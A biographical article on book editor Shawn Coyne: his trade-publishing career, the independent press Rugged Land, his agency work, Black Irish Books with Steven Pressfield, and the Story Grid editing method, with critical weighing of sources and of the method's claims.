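# The career of Shawn Coyne, from book editor to founder of Story Grid and co-author of a book on AI

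## Editor, independent publisher and agent, 1986 to 2010

Shawn Coyne is an American book editor who has also worked as a publisher, literary agent and writer. He founded Story Grid, a company that teaches his method for finding what works and what fails in a story. In 2023 he began publishing *Mentoring the Machines*, a serial book on artificial intelligence written with the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke. Before that, he spent nearly twenty years in New York trade publishing, which sells books to general readers through bookshops. Much of what follows comes from Coyne's own accounts. The trade press also quoted him at the time, from 1997 on, and its reports are more reliable for dates.

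A book normally reaches a large publisher through a literary agent, who sends the manuscript or proposal to editors, negotiates the writer's contract and takes a percentage of the writer's earnings. At the publisher, an acquiring editor chooses the book, makes the offer and then works on the text with the author. Most of the offer is an advance, money the house pays against future royalties. A book "earns out" when its royalties exceed the advance, and many never do. Editors usually buy for an imprint, a named line of books within a house, often devoted to one kind of book. Coyne said in Story Grid's *Transcript from Shawn Coyne's December 2, 2014 Interview with Dave Bullis* (2014) that when he started, the only way to get published was to be picked by an agent and then accepted by one of the fifteen or twenty houses the agent approached.

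In April 1997 Coyne, by then a senior editor at Doubleday, bought a first novel by Colonel David Hackworth, Newsweek's military affairs correspondent, from the agent Henry Morrison. The novel existed only as a proposal, but Hackworth's Vietnam memoir, *About Face*, had sold more than 100,000 copies. According to Publishers Weekly's *Coyne and the Colonel* (1997), Coyne set a floor of $750,000. A floor is an opening bid that fixes the minimum price in an auction and usually gives the bidder the right to top everyone else's last offer. Coyne said he "wanted to scare off other publishers", and he did. He planned the book as Doubleday's lead fiction title for autumn 1998.

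### From toxicology to Doubleday

Coyne writes in *Story Grid Universe* that he earned a biology degree from Harvard College in 1986, graduating magna cum laude for a thesis based on research at the Charles A. Dana Laboratory of Toxicology in the Harvard School of Public Health. He says his findings "inspired" a 1990 paper by Mandana Sassanfar and Leona Samson in *The Journal of Biological Chemistry*, and that they acknowledged his work, though he is not a co-author. The paper concerns a yeast enzyme that repairs DNA by removing a stray methyl group, a small cluster of atoms, from a damaged base. In *Shawn Coyne Explains The Story Grid and Why Every Author Needs It*, he told Kleinman that he had wanted to be a doctor until he started the work required to become one.

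Coyne entered publishing in 1991 as an editorial assistant, according to the biography in Story Grid's online shop. At Dell he worked for Jackie Farber, who edited the crime novelist Elmore Leonard. Farber gave him Leonard's first drafts, including those of *Rum Punch*, which Quentin Tarantino filmed as *Jackie Brown*, and *Pronto*, whose marshal Raylan Givens later became the hero of the television series *Justified*. This apprenticeship was the only training available, since no school taught story editing. When Coyne began buying books himself, he "felt like a fraud" because he had only gut reactions to give his authors, he said in the Story Grid interview. He later learned much of the vocabulary he lacked from the screenwriting teacher Robert McKee.

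Coyne moved from Dell to St. Martin's Press and then to Doubleday. According to the shop biography, he became a senior editor five years after he started, which would be 1996, with the job of launching a new crime fiction imprint. The biography doesn't name the house or the imprint. Coyne told Kleinman that he was at Doubleday in 1996, editing Steven Pressfield's novel *Gates of Fire*, so the imprint could have been Doubleday's, or St. Martin's if he launched it just before he moved. The trade reports that quote him at Doubleday call him a senior editor and don't mention an imprint of his own, but they give much more detail about the crime writers he published there.

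### How a house built a crime writer

In the 1990s, American publishers signed many crime novelists for little money, developed them over several years, and promoted the few who could attract a large readership. This approach suited crime fiction because much of it comes in series, and a reader who discovers the fifth book may go back and buy the first four.

In October 1999 Publishers Weekly asked editors across the trade how they developed writers. Nita Taublib of Bantam began planning a writer's long-term career on the day she bought the book. The paperback house NAL had published a new Tamar Myers title every six months for three years, so that shops would stock a shelf of her books rather than a single copy. Mysterious Press had just begun publishing unknown writers directly in mass-market paperback, the cheap pocket format, because an audience grew faster in that format. St. Martin's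 had opened a crime imprint, Minotaur, with a plan for 175 books a year, and its associate publisher, John Cunningham, argued that new authors would get attention there that they might miss in a larger house.

Coyne's authors in that report were at different stages of their careers. Mo Hayder was a British newcomer whose first novel, *Birdman*, was due in January 2000. Doubleday, a hardcover publisher, and Dell, a paperback publisher, had jointly signed her for several books before she had sold a copy in America. Coyne promised a national tour and advertising aimed at readers who love frightening suspense.

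Robert Crais was twelve years into his career as a novelist when Doubleday published *L.A. Requiem* in June 1999. CrimeReads' *Robert Crais* dates his first novel to 1987, and in *Lou Aronica*, the publisher Lou Aronica, who launched the Crime Line mystery imprint at Bantam, lists Crais and Elizabeth George among the bestselling authors he helped to develop there. Doubleday gave *L.A. Requiem* a new cover design, advertising and a tour of several cities. Coyne took the result as proof that a concentrated campaign, built on what the novel was about, could bring in a whole new readership. For James Lee Burke, already a star, Doubleday arranged an eighteen-city tour to promote *Heartwood* that August. Coyne called the turnout phenomenal and credited it with putting the book on a number of bestseller lists.

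One of Coyne's techniques was to time paperback releases to promote new hardcovers. Doubleday's paperback partners (Bantam, Dell and Ballantine) would put an author's previous novel on sale about a month before the next hardcover appeared, so readers who liked the paperback could then find the new book in the same shop. The approach sounds sensible, but everyone who vouched for such methods in Publishers Weekly was also selling the books, and Coyne offered no sales figures. He also said that there was no secret formula for making a bestselling author and that he went case by case.

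By the following spring, big publishers were cutting their mystery lists. Frederick (2000), in *Mystery*, collected editors' accounts of the decade. Susanne Kirk of Scribner had bought Patricia Cornwell's first novel for $6,000 and published 26 mysteries in 1990, the year it came out. In 2000 she was publishing 11 or 12. Jennifer Fisher of Avon/Morrow said an editor could no longer put twenty titles on a list and hope that five would do well. Small presses, which could break even on fewer sales, were picking up the writers whom the big houses dropped. Martin Shepard of the Permanent Press estimated that a big house had to sell at least 10,000 copies of a book, while his own covered its costs at about 1,000. Coyne was cheerful, saying that literary readers who would not have touched a crime novel a few years earlier were now buying Crais, Michael Connelly and Ian Rankin.

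Years later he used the baseball comparison himself, saying in the Story Grid interview that before self-publishing, writers had no Double-A or Triple-A league to learn in. This seems to contradict the earlier comparison, but the publishing houses developed only writers they had under contract. Writers whom agents turned away had nowhere to improve in public.

### Rugged Land

Coyne left Doubleday to start his own company, Rugged Land, with Webster Stone, a film producer and book packager (someone who develops books and sells them to publishers nearly complete). Coyne's biography in Story Grid's shop says he became an independent publisher in 1999, and in the 2014 interview he said 2000, but the trade reports support 2001. Frederick was still quoting him as a Doubleday senior editor in late April 2000, which is strong evidence against 1999. Publishers Weekly covered the company's launch in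 September 2001, when its first book was still six months away. Coyne may have begun planning the company in 2000.

The company planned to publish six hardcovers a year, two each in winter, spring and fall. A wealthy backer had promised to invest between $1 million and $3 million for at least three years, but the magazine's wording is unclear on whether that meant each year or in total. Either way, the company needed its early books to sell. A total of $1 million over three years would give about $55,000 for each of eighteen hardcovers, to cover the advance, printing, publicity and rent. Three million dollars a year would give $500,000 a book, still less than Coyne had bid for one Hackworth novel in 1997.

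Rugged Land published few titles, but its print runs were as large as a big publisher's. The first title, due in March 2002, was *A Nasty Bit of Rough* by the CBS golf analyst David Feherty, with a first printing of about 75,000 copies. *Henry's List of Wrongs*, by the screenwriter John Scott Shepard, was to follow in April with 35,000. At the Permanent Press, a printing of 5,000 that sold out would have counted as a bestseller. Hackworth's *Steel My Soldiers' Hearts* and Pressfield's *The War of Art* came next, and both authors had worked with Coyne at Doubleday. Coyne's connections at St. Martin's helped with distribution, and the sales force of Holtzbrinck, which owned St. Martin's, sold the books to shops.

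The company's temporary offices were within seven blocks of the World Trade Center. After the September 11 attacks, it moved to its permanent offices on Canal Street before the builders had finished.

Rugged Land had bestsellers by Brett Favre, the football quarterback, and Chris Wallace, the television journalist. It also published the quarterback Joe Namath and Judith Belushi Pisano, the widow of the comedian John Belushi. According to Coyne's biography, a third of the company's original titles reached major bestseller lists, counting several newspapers' lists and regional ones as major. Even so, Stone left in 2006. Coyne published the last few books in the spring of 2007 and sold the assets to a buyer he would not name. Rights to some unpublished books went back to their authors. One of these books was a biography of the comedian Chris Farley, which Viking then bought for a six-figure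 sum. Coyne told Publishers Weekly he wished he had been the agent on it.

The founders explained the failure differently. In 2007 Coyne said that Stone had left over "philosophical differences" about the company's direction, and that he himself had grown tired of doing everything from hiring publicists to signing authors. In 2016, when Stone revived the name as Rugged Land Media, he told Publishers Weekly that a difference of opinion had contributed. He also thought the company had published too many books. He would have liked far fewer, with more publicity for each, but the distributor kept wanting more.

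Stone's account can be partly checked. Six hardcovers a year for six years makes 36, the number given in Coyne's biography. Two books for each of the seventeen seasons from the first list in early 2002 to the last in spring 2007 makes 34. The company therefore published about as many hardcovers as it had announced before the distributor sold any. It also published fourteen trade paperbacks, which may reflect pressure for more product, though some were probably reprints of its own hardcovers.

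So if over-publishing hurt Rugged Land, most of it had been planned from the start. Stone may have come to think that six titles a year was already too many and found that the distributor would not let him cut back. His plan to publish two to four titles a year at the revived company fits that reading. The "philosophical differences" may then have been a disagreement about over-publishing, but neither man told the magazine so.

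Getting a third of Rugged Land's books onto bestseller lists would be a remarkable record. In 2016, Stone was hoping for one hit in every six or eight books. If Coyne's figure is right, the company's problem was less its choice of books than the cost of each one. His relief in 2007 at no longer having to worry about inventory also suggests this. He later told Kleinman that Rugged Land "burned to the ground" and that he had to rebuild his career. In the Story Grid interview, he said he had started the company about ten years too soon, before e-books and self-publishing changed the trade.

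### Agent and co-author

Coyne was still winding down Rugged Land when Richard Abate called from Endeavor, a Hollywood talent agency with a book division in New York. He joined in 2007 and told Publishers Weekly that the work was not so different, since Rugged Land had already been thinking up ideas and finding authors to write them. An agent could do this without needing a warehouse. He stayed for about two years. When Endeavor merged with William Morris, Coyne said, the firm asked people to "volunteer to be fired". He gladly accepted because he had found that he did not much like having a boss.

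Around 2009 he set up his own agency, Genre Management. Pressfield was one of its first clients. Coyne also represented the playwright David Mamet for his books, McKee, several Wall Street Journal reporters, and the thriller writer Matthew Quirk, author of *The 500*. The biography in Story Grid's shop lists McKee and Pressfield as his clients at Endeavor, along with Feherty and the journalists Scott Patterson and Anita Raghavan. But Coyne told Kleinman that he began representing Pressfield around 2009, so the biography may combine the clients of the two agencies. By December 2014 Coyne had fifteen clients, all under contract, and was not looking for more. Some had been with him a long time, including Feherty, who had written Rugged Land's first book, and Pressfield, who had followed him through three jobs.

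Coyne grew up in Pittsburgh as the American steel industry peaked and then rapidly collapsed. With Chad Millman, whom he described as the editor in chief of ESPN's magazine, he wrote a book about that collapse and the rise of the city's football team, the Steelers, in the 1970s. Penguin published *The Ones Who Hit the Hardest* in 2010. Bookswagon's *Shawn Coyne* page gives the subtitle as *The Steelers, the Cowboys, the '70s and the Fight for America's Soul*. Coyne had also ghostwritten books, and came to think he did it to hide. He told Kleinman that he felt cheated of the credit when a ghostwritten book succeeded, and that when one failed he felt the person on the cover was taking his blame. He resolved to put his name on almost everything he wrote.

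It is uncertain how many books Coyne worked on. He told Kleinman that he had used his method to edit and publish more than 300. *Story Grid Universe* gives a total of 374, with revenue of over $150 million, or roughly $400,000 a book, but does not state whose revenue this was or over what period. In *Why subscribe?*, an introduction to his newsletter, Coyne claims more than 400 published titles. The totals differ partly because the 374 include books he "analyzed" or "marketed" as well as those he edited. *Shawn Coyne*, a page from Black Irish Books, the publishing company he later founded with Pressfield, names about fifty people whose work he acquired, edited, published or represented, from Barbara Bush to Jon Krakauer, but does not specify which he did for whom. Trade reports from the time show that he worked on books by Hackworth, Crais, Burke, Hayder and Feherty.

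## The partnership with Steven Pressfield and Black Irish Books

Steven Pressfield had published one novel, *The Legend of Bagger Vance*, before *Gates of Fire*, the book that brought him to Coyne. It retells the battle of Thermopylae in 480 BC, where three hundred Spartans and their Greek allies held a pass against a huge Persian army. The idea came from a passage in Herodotus in which a local man warns that the Persians' arrows will hide the sun, and an officer named Dienekes answers that the Spartans will fight in the shade. On his website's page about the novel, Pressfield recalls thinking that nobody else would care about a battle whose name readers could neither spell nor pronounce.

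The manuscript of Pressfield's novel ran to 802 pages in 1996, and his agent saw no chance of selling it unless he cut three hundred, according to *Thank You Tom Guinzburg* (Pressfield, 2021). Coyne, then at Doubleday, was the only editor in New York to make an offer, according to Black Irish Books' page for *The War of Art*, a later Pressfield book. Coyne and Pressfield founded the press, so this flattering account of Coyne comes from an interested source, but Pressfield would have known about the refusals. The novel has sold more than a million copies.

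The press dates their first meeting to that offer, in 1998, but Coyne said in the 2014 Story Grid interview that he had known Pressfield since 1995. Neither year fits the novel's timeline well. Doubleday published it in 1998, and a publisher usually needs most of a year to turn an accepted manuscript into a finished book, so an offer in 1998 would have come very late. In 1995 Pressfield probably had no manuscript to sell. Coyne told Kleinman that he was editing the book in 1996, which points to an offer that year, or in 1997 if the cuts took a long time. By 2014 Coyne had edited all but three or four of Pressfield's projects.

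### *The War of Art*

In 2002 Rugged Land published a short nonfiction book by Pressfield about why people don't do the creative work they want to do. Pressfield had called it *The Writer's Life*. Coyne came up with the title *The War of Art*, which reverses the title of Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* and suits an author who writes about soldiers.

Pressfield's answer in the book is an inner force he calls Resistance. He writes that most people have two lives, the one they live and an unlived one within them, and that Resistance stands between the two. Sonderbooks' *Review of The War of Art, by Steven Pressfield* quotes his first examples, which have little to do with art: a treadmill gathering dust in the attic, an abandoned diet, a meditation practice that lapsed. Black Irish Books' *About* lists fear, self-doubt, procrastination, arrogance and perfectionism as forms of Resistance. Pressfield's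 remedy is to behave like a professional, who works every day regardless of mood. Coyne described this attitude with a line Pressfield likes to quote from the Bhagavad Gita, that people have a right to their work but not to its fruits.

The book urges writers on rather than explaining their psychology. Having a single name for every reason not to work can greatly help someone who is afraid to start. It is less useful to a writer who has stopped because the manuscript is bad, since that doubt will also feel like Resistance. The Sonderbooks reviewer found a lot to agree and disagree with. The book has sold 500,000 copies, according to SleuthSayers' *The Pressfield Synchronicities* (2024).

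It is unclear how *The War of Art* passed to Black Irish after the sale of Rugged Land's assets. The bookseller Porchlight Books' listing dates the Black Irish edition to January 11, 2012. Black Irish also took on *Do the Work*, which Pressfield had first published with the Domino Project, a venture run by the marketing writer Seth Godin. So the new press could sell books that already had readers, an advantage Rugged Land had mostly lacked.

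### The refused giveaway

Pressfield and Coyne had a blog before they started a publishing company. It began with material about Afghanistan. Pressfield then agreed to write a weekly post that would work like another chapter of *The War of Art*, though he expected to run out of ideas after four or five. *The Evolution of This Blog* (Pressfield, 2013), written about two hundred posts later, describes how Coyne started writing there about publishing and editing, how their colleague Callie Oettinger started writing about publicity, and how some of the ideas grew too long for posts and became books.

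A quarrel over a novel, *The Profession*, pushed Coyne and Pressfield into publishing. The thriller is set a generation into the future, when mercenaries fight outside the traditional rules of war and a charismatic general rises to power. Coyne and Pressfield wanted to give 5,000 copies to Americans serving in Iraq and Afghanistan. Coyne reasoned that people at war spend much of their time on standby and read a lot, so if they had the book early, they might start talking about it with people outside the military before it went on sale.

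The publisher, part of Random House, said no because it had invested a lot in the book and did not want to give any copies away. It still refused when Pressfield and Coyne offered to pay for the copies themselves. Coyne remembers leaving the company's Manhattan tower dejected, crossing the street with Pressfield for a cheeseburger, and suggesting over the meal that they do something on their own.

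A publisher could have had sensible reasons to refuse, such as the cost of handling the copies or a fear that giving them away would reduce sales. The only account of the meeting is Coyne's. Still, the offer to pay removed the most obvious objection.

They decided to make a different book for the same readers. *The Warrior Ethos* is a short collection of stories about the codes that soldiers have lived by, mostly from ancient writers such as Plutarch and Xenophon. Soldiers who had read *Gates of Fire* had been writing to Pressfield, and many felt that the "gray areas" of their wars had cut them off from the ideals that had made them enlist. Pressfield says on his website that the military edition measured 4¾ by 7 inches, to fit the cargo pocket of a uniform, and had "not for sale" printed on the back. Friends on active duty helped ship the books, sometimes 500 to a single battalion.

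Coyne says they gave away about 23,000 copies because units in Afghanistan kept asking for more. They then put the book on sale "as a lark". It sold fifty copies, then sixty, and before long 1,500 a month. By December 2014 the total was about 60,000.

Pressfield gives a different account, in which they began the experiment in 2012, printed 18,000 copies and gave them all to American troops. The book itself must have come out earlier. Tertulia, an online bookshop, dates it to March 2011, and in May of that year Pressfield (2011) told his readers in *This Week and Next* that they could read the full text free online or buy it from Amazon. If the military printing did come in 2012, the book went on sale before most of the giveaway, and Coyne has the order backwards. Most of the details would fit together if the giveaway started in 2011 and ran into 2012, and a second printing supplied the other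 5,000 copies.

Coyne's sales figure is plausible. Selling 60,000 copies in the roughly 45 months from March 2011 to December 2014 works out to about 1,300 a month, so sales must have reached 1,500 a month quickly and stayed near there. His explanation, that "it's all word of mouth", is harder to accept, because the Marine Corps also required the book. Edward H. Carpenter, a Marine officer, found it in Afghanistan in 2013 at the top of a list that the Commandant had made mandatory reading for all Marines, though the free copies may well have helped the book reach the Commandant. In his book-length reply, *Steven Pressfield's "The Warrior Ethos"*, Carpenter called the book a rambling mixture of hero worship, mysticism and pop psychology, and objected to its treatment of women.

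### A press run alongside day jobs

The company takes its name from Coyne. "Black Irish" is a term for dark-haired Irish people who, according to legend, descend from shipwrecked sailors of the Spanish Armada. The founders liked the Black Irish reputation for fighting, and they chose "Get in the ring" as their motto and a boxing glove as their logo. An earlier design showed a shot glass with a tear running down one side, but they decided it was a little melodramatic.

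The brand seems to have come after the first book. Coyne's biography in Story Grid's shop dates the founding to 2011, but Pressfield (2012) introduced "our new banner, Black Irish Books" in June 2012, in *Announcing “Turning Pro”*. The Creative Penn (2012), a website for independent authors, took *Turning Pro*, the sequel to *The War of Art*, to be the press's first title.

*Turning Pro* shows how the business worked. The first printing was "modest", and readers could order it from the press's own online store as well as from Amazon and Barnes & Noble. The store needed more than a month of technical adjustments before it was ready. Selling a small printing to people who already read the blog every week put far less money at risk than Rugged Land's large print runs had.

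Overheads were low because both men had other work. Pressfield told a reader in 2014 that their expectations were low too, and that they just wanted to pay the rent and do what they liked. This left room to fail, and Coyne said the press had made a lot of mistakes but aimed to make ones it could survive. When in doubt, they would rather be too generous than too stingy, since an unknown author has more to fear from being ignored than from piracy.

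Coyne credited Godin and Pressfield with changing how he thought about selling. He used to ask how he could manipulate people into parting with $20. Godin's "permission marketing" means telling people about something they might find interesting and sending more only to those who agree. Coyne planned to publish his own book, *The Story Grid*, at Black Irish because he could give things away and try promotions that a large publisher would never consider.

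Bulk orders also suited the model. In December 2021 the store was offering 50% off any order of ten or more copies of a Pressfield title (Pressfield, 2021, *Save 50% when you …*). Pressfield had just signed forty copies of *The War of Art* for a friend who runs coaching groups. Publishers commonly give up around half the cover price to shops and wholesalers, so by selling direct, Black Irish could pass that share on to the buyer.

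### *Solitary* and *The Lion's Gate*

For its first few years the press published only Pressfield. That changed because Giora Romm, the Israeli air force's first fighter ace, mentioned during a conversation in a car in Israel that he had published a book, but only in Hebrew. Pressfield was there to interview air force pilots for *The Lion's Gate*, a book about the Six Day War of 1967.

Romm had ejected from his Mirage over the Nile Delta with a broken arm and a leg shattered in a dozen places. The Egyptians kept him in solitary confinement and tortured him. After a prisoner exchange he flew again and led a squadron in combat, and the book is as much about that recovery as about his captivity. It was a bestseller in Israel as *Tulip Four*, his call sign on the day he was shot down. Pressfield, in California, read the English translation in one sitting and called Coyne in New York for a blunt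 second opinion.

In *How Black Irish Acquired its First Book*, Pressfield says he first meant to help Romm find a large publisher and then step aside. He wondered whether Black Irish was too small to do the book justice, and whether publishing it there would be unfair to Romm. Then he told himself to stop, because these were "Resistance thoughts". But they were also reasonable questions about distribution, and the idea of Resistance can lead someone to dismiss a real objection along with a fear.

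*Solitary* came out in June 2014, the same month as *Left of Bang*, another military title from the press. On the day of Pressfield's post, Black Irish emailed its readers a two-day offer of the e-book for $1.99. One reader, who had paid Amazon $9.99 that morning, complained that the publicity needed better coordination, while another who had seen the offer first was delighted with the saving. The press could reach its followers within hours at almost no cost, but the discount mostly reached people already on its list. Coyne's biography lists both books among the press's bestsellers, without giving figures.

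Under the same post, a reader asked why Pressfield had taken *The Lion's Gate* to another publisher. He replied that it was "way too big for Black Irish" and needed a sales force, a major distribution network to get it into bookshops, and the credibility of a major house. The two men still pursued their old idea of giving books away, and the large house agreed to offer free copies, though only 200 rather than 5,000. *The Lion's Gate Book Giveaways After-Action Report* (2015) includes a message from a Black Irish reader who had missed out on one.

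Pressfield has kept his fiction with large publishers even when they didn't want it. He and Coyne rebuilt his thriller *36 Righteous Men* after a first version failed, and both thought the new version was a huge success. Publishers called it too dark and depressing. With three years of work apparently lost, Pressfield called Sterling Lord, then 98, who had been his agent in the days of *Gates of Fire*. Lord sold the book to W. W. Norton within three weeks, Pressfield told his readers in *Up From the Trenches* when the novel came out in November 2019. One reader asked why Pressfield, who co-owned Black Irish Books, hadn't considered publishing it himself.

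In December 2018, Black Irish launched JABs, a series of short books by Pressfield for subscribers. Two of them, both called *Starting Over*, told the story of the failed draft and included a good part of Coyne's editing notes.

### The press in 2025 and 2026

Black Irish is still in business on a small scale. Coyne's biography credits him with more than twenty-five titles there since 2011, about half the number Rugged Land published in six years. In December 2025 the press called itself "a bookstore for writers and artists only" (Black Irish Books, *A bookstore for writers and artists only*) and was promoting JABs and bulk orders. The middle of its home page showed a raw programming error. The store was still selling *The Warrior Ethos* in August 2026.

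Pressfield still takes his new fiction to other publishers. Norton released his novel *The Arcadian* on May 26, 2026 (Bookreporter, *The Arcadian*). Pressfield has also kept up the giveaways that began with the quarrel, which is now over. A week after the novel came out, he asked his blog's readers whether they would enter a free draw for signed copies, and well over a hundred replied, nearly all saying yes (Pressfield, 2026).

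Coyne's current role in the press is harder to establish. In August 2026 the Black Irish Books website still called him "our partner", but some of its text is years old. Its biography of Pressfield, for example, describes *36 Righteous Men* as "coming in 2019". Pressfield and Diana, who helps him with promotion, put together the prizes for the 2026 draw, and he didn't mention Coyne. Coyne most likely remains a co-owner but does little of the daily work.

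## The Story Grid method and company

Coyne built his method because he couldn't find a book that taught how to edit a story. The editors he asked said they listed the characters and what each one did, then tried to see whether it made sense. In the 2014 Story Grid interview, he said editors and writers lacked the kind of shared language that car mechanics have. Two mechanics can discuss a broken engine because both know what a carburetor is, and he wanted something similar for stories.

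Coyne started using his own system in 1995 or 1996, he told the novelist and podcaster Joanna Penn in February 2015. *Gates of Fire* was one of the first manuscripts he tried it on. When Coyne told Pressfield, its author, that he was going to put his grid on the book, Pressfield had no idea what he meant. For years afterwards Coyne mostly kept the system to himself, because he thought nobody would understand it and also that everybody else must already know whatever he knew. Pressfield, who believes writers have to learn to edit themselves, finally asked to see the system and told Coyne to write a book about it.

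That took fifteen months. Coyne opened the Story Grid website in September 2014 and gave away much of the material there while he finished. Black Irish published *The Story Grid: What Good Editors Know* in 2015. Later that year, Coyne launched a podcast with Tim Grahl, a book marketer billed on the show as a "struggling writer".

### Genre and the one-page plan

A writer using the method first decides what kind of story they are telling. Coyne told Penn that the big mistake writers make is to fear genre or look down on it. In *Story Grid 101*, a primer from Story Grid (2020), he sorts stories into twelve genres. Nine describe the outer action and follow from what the protagonist wants: action, war, horror, crime, thriller, western, love, performance and society. The other three (status, morality and worldview) describe an inner change and follow from what the protagonist needs. A novel can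 have both an outer and an inner genre. *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, is a love story in which the inner change is Elizabeth Bennet growing up.

A story must include its genre's conventions, which set up the reader's expectations, and its obligatory events, which fulfill them. A murder mystery needs an investigator and a scene in which someone finds the body. A horror story needs the moment when the monster has the victim at its mercy. Coyne said in the Story Grid interview that many writers leave such scenes out, and that his advice was sometimes as simple as pointing out that nobody in the murder mystery was dead. In *The Four Core Framework*, Coyne (2020) later gave each genre a central need, life value, emotion and event. For a love story, the need is connection and the event is a proof of love, such as the sacrifice Darcy makes to help Elizabeth's family.

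The writer then fills in the Foolscap. Pressfield sketches a whole story on one sheet of a yellow legal pad, and Coyne borrowed the habit and the name. The full sheet has about thirty questions, but the primer reduces them to six:

- What is the genre?
- What are its conventions and obligatory events?
- Who tells the story, and by what device?
- What do the characters want and need?
- What is the theme, in a sentence?
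- What happens in the beginning hook, the middle build and the ending payoff?

Coyne's main example is *The Silence of the Lambs*, Thomas Harris's thriller about FBI trainee Clarice Starling. In the hook, Starling gets the job of interviewing Hannibal Lecter, an imprisoned killer. In the build, Lecter escapes. In the payoff, Starling catches and kills another murderer, Buffalo Bill. As a rule of thumb, Coyne gives the three parts 25, 50 and 25 percent of a book's length.

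### What a scene has to do

Coyne divides a story into nested units, from the beat (a small change in a character's behavior) up through scenes, sequences and acts to the whole. He puts most weight on the scene. Every scene must shift a story value from positive to negative or the reverse, or make a good situation better or a bad one worse. He told Penn that if nothing shifts, the writer may have produced exposition or fancy prose, but not a scene.

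Story values run along a scale with four steps:

| Positive value | Contrary | Opposite | Negation of the negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Unfairness | Injustice | Tyranny |
| Life | Unconsciousness | Death | Damnation |

The last column lists something worse than each value's opposite. Injustice is the opposite of justice, as when someone commits a crime and gets away with it. Tyranny is worse because the people who run the courts are committing the crimes, so the victim has nobody to appeal to. Damnation is worse than death in a similar way, because a damned character can't escape even by dying.

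Coyne thinks breakout novels tend to go that far, and he gave Penn the example of Robert Crais's *L.A. Requiem*. In 1999 he had credited the book's success to its marketing. Both explanations may be true, but Coyne had no way to separate their effects.

A scene can change a value other than the book's main one. Coyne's example is a scene in a crime novel, where the main value is justice. The detective starts the scene hopeful because he has a lead that could solve the case, but midway through the lead fails, and he ends in despair. The killer is still as free as before, so the scene has changed the detective's hope without affecting justice, and the reader wants to know what the detective will do next.

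Coyne also requires five parts in every scene, which he calls the Five Commandments of Storytelling. He didn't take the detective through all five, so the missing parts are invented here. The inciting incident upsets the balance when a witness gives the detective a name. The turning point is an unexpected event that shifts the value, in this case the discovery that the named man has a perfect alibi. This forces a crisis, which is a choice between two bad options or between two good ones that can't both be had. The detective can admit he has nothing, or he can press the witness and risk losing her cooperation. The climax is his decision to press her. In the resolution, she stops talking and he goes home with no case.

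### *The Silence of the Lambs* on one sheet

The next step is a spreadsheet with a row for every scene. The columns record the scene's word count, events, value shift, turning point, point of view, place, time covered, and the characters present or mentioned. Coyne told Kleinman that each scene raises about sixteen questions, so he had to answer 1,024 for the 64 scenes in *The Silence of the Lambs*.

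In the row for the first scene, FBI section chief Jack Crawford calls Starling to his office and offers her the interview with Lecter. She probably won't get another assignment if she declines, but accepting exposes her to a dangerous killer. She accepts, and the value moves from "ignored" to "chosen".

Coyne then combines the spreadsheet with the Foolscap on an 11-by-17-inch sheet of graph paper. In a post on the Story Grid website, he draws a horizontal line across the middle and gives each scene one box along it. He writes the scene's event above the line if it ends well and below if it ends badly. Vertical lines after scenes 12 and 50 separate the hook, the build and the payoff. A solid curve across the page shows the outer value, life, and a dashed curve shows the inner value, Starling's view of the world.

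Starling begins safe and naive. Over the first twelve scenes, the life curve falls as her work gets more dangerous, while the worldview curve rises because she loses her illusions and learns how the FBI operates. The curves cross in scene 12, when Crawford pulls her out of the academy to help investigate a new victim. She is closer to death than she has ever been, and she seems to have been right that good work earns promotion.

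Some of what Coyne finds this way is good criticism. Ten of the twelve opening scenes are from Starling's point of view, so the reader bonds with her first. The other two follow Crawford, whose wife is in a coma. Her condition prepares the reader for death and makes Crawford more sympathetic, even though he is manipulating Starling.

The graph is less exact than it looks, because anyone using the method has to make hundreds of judgments. Coyne marks Starling's early illusions as negative but admits that some people would call them positive. Marking them positive would start the dashed curve above the line and make the opening look quite different. He counts 18,152 words in the hook out of 96,299, or 19 percent, and accepts that as close enough to his figure of 25 percent. The Story Grid primer scores the second scene in two different ways. In one chapter, the scene includes Starling's meeting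 with Lecter and ends positively. In another, it ends with Starling as bait, and Lecter's welcome belongs to the third scene.

### What came from Robert McKee

Overland's *Robert McKee and storytelling* describes McKee as the best-known screenwriting teacher in the world. It praises his taste in films but is wary of his certainty. Coyne read McKee's book *Story*, went to his seminars and about a decade later became his agent. By 2015 they were working together on a book about dialogue.

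Much of the theory in the Story Grid is McKee's. The idea that scenes turn on values with a positive or negative charge comes from him, and StorytellingDB's *The Thematic Square (Robert McKee)* credits him with the four-step scale and uses the same example of justice and tyranny. Coyne has openly acknowledged this. He said in the Story Grid interview that he thought McKee's principles were perfect and wanted to make them practical, so that he could tell a writer, for instance, that the inciting incident in act three was weaker than the one in act two. Coyne added the spreadsheet, the graph and the routine of working through them in order.

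*Story* came out in 1997, a year or two after Coyne says he began using the grid. Either the first version of the grid was much simpler than the one he published, or he started using it later than he remembers.

### Form or formula

Story methods like Story Grid attract the complaint that everyone who follows them will write the same book. Caldwell (2024), in *Breaking the Story Formula*, makes this complaint about popular rivals such as the Hero's Journey and Save the Cat. Caldwell finds them invaluable for organizing a complex story and getting through a first draft, but thinks relying on them too much makes the story predictable.

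Coyne replies that writing and editing are separate jobs. A writer should draft as fast as possible, without rereading yesterday's pages, and use the grid only when the draft is finished. He suggested to Penn that writers put on a different shirt or hat to mark the change. He described the grid to Kleinman as "form," not "a formula." Much of it is for drafts that aren't working, and a writer whose first draft works can ignore it.

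This answers writers who worry that the scheme will keep them from writing. It answers Caldwell's point less well, because a free first draft can still become predictable if the writer edits it against the same checklist as everyone else. Coyne knows this danger, and in another post on the Story Grid website he warns thriller writers against the subplot in which the villain kills the hero's lover, because readers see it coming and give up on the book. But writers need taste and wide reading, which a spreadsheet can't supply, to know which conventions have gone stale.

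The company's current teaching is also less consistent with the reply than the 2015 book was, because students in its main course get a "seed" and a checklist for each practice scene before they write it.

Academics have raised a version of this objection too. Coyne's primer states that a single story structure "transcends time and cultures", but scholars largely gave up looking for such structures after the 1960s. Simmons, who teaches story models at George Mason University, explains in *Story Grammar* that they did so because any model leaves something out and may just reflect its author's biases. Simmons still finds the models useful, and the statistician George Box made the same point when he said that all models are wrong but some are useful. The Story Grid is easy to defend as a useful model, but Coyne claims more for it than that.

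### Does it improve books?

The evidence is thin. It consists of testimonials, Coyne's own record and a few success stories from people the company trained.

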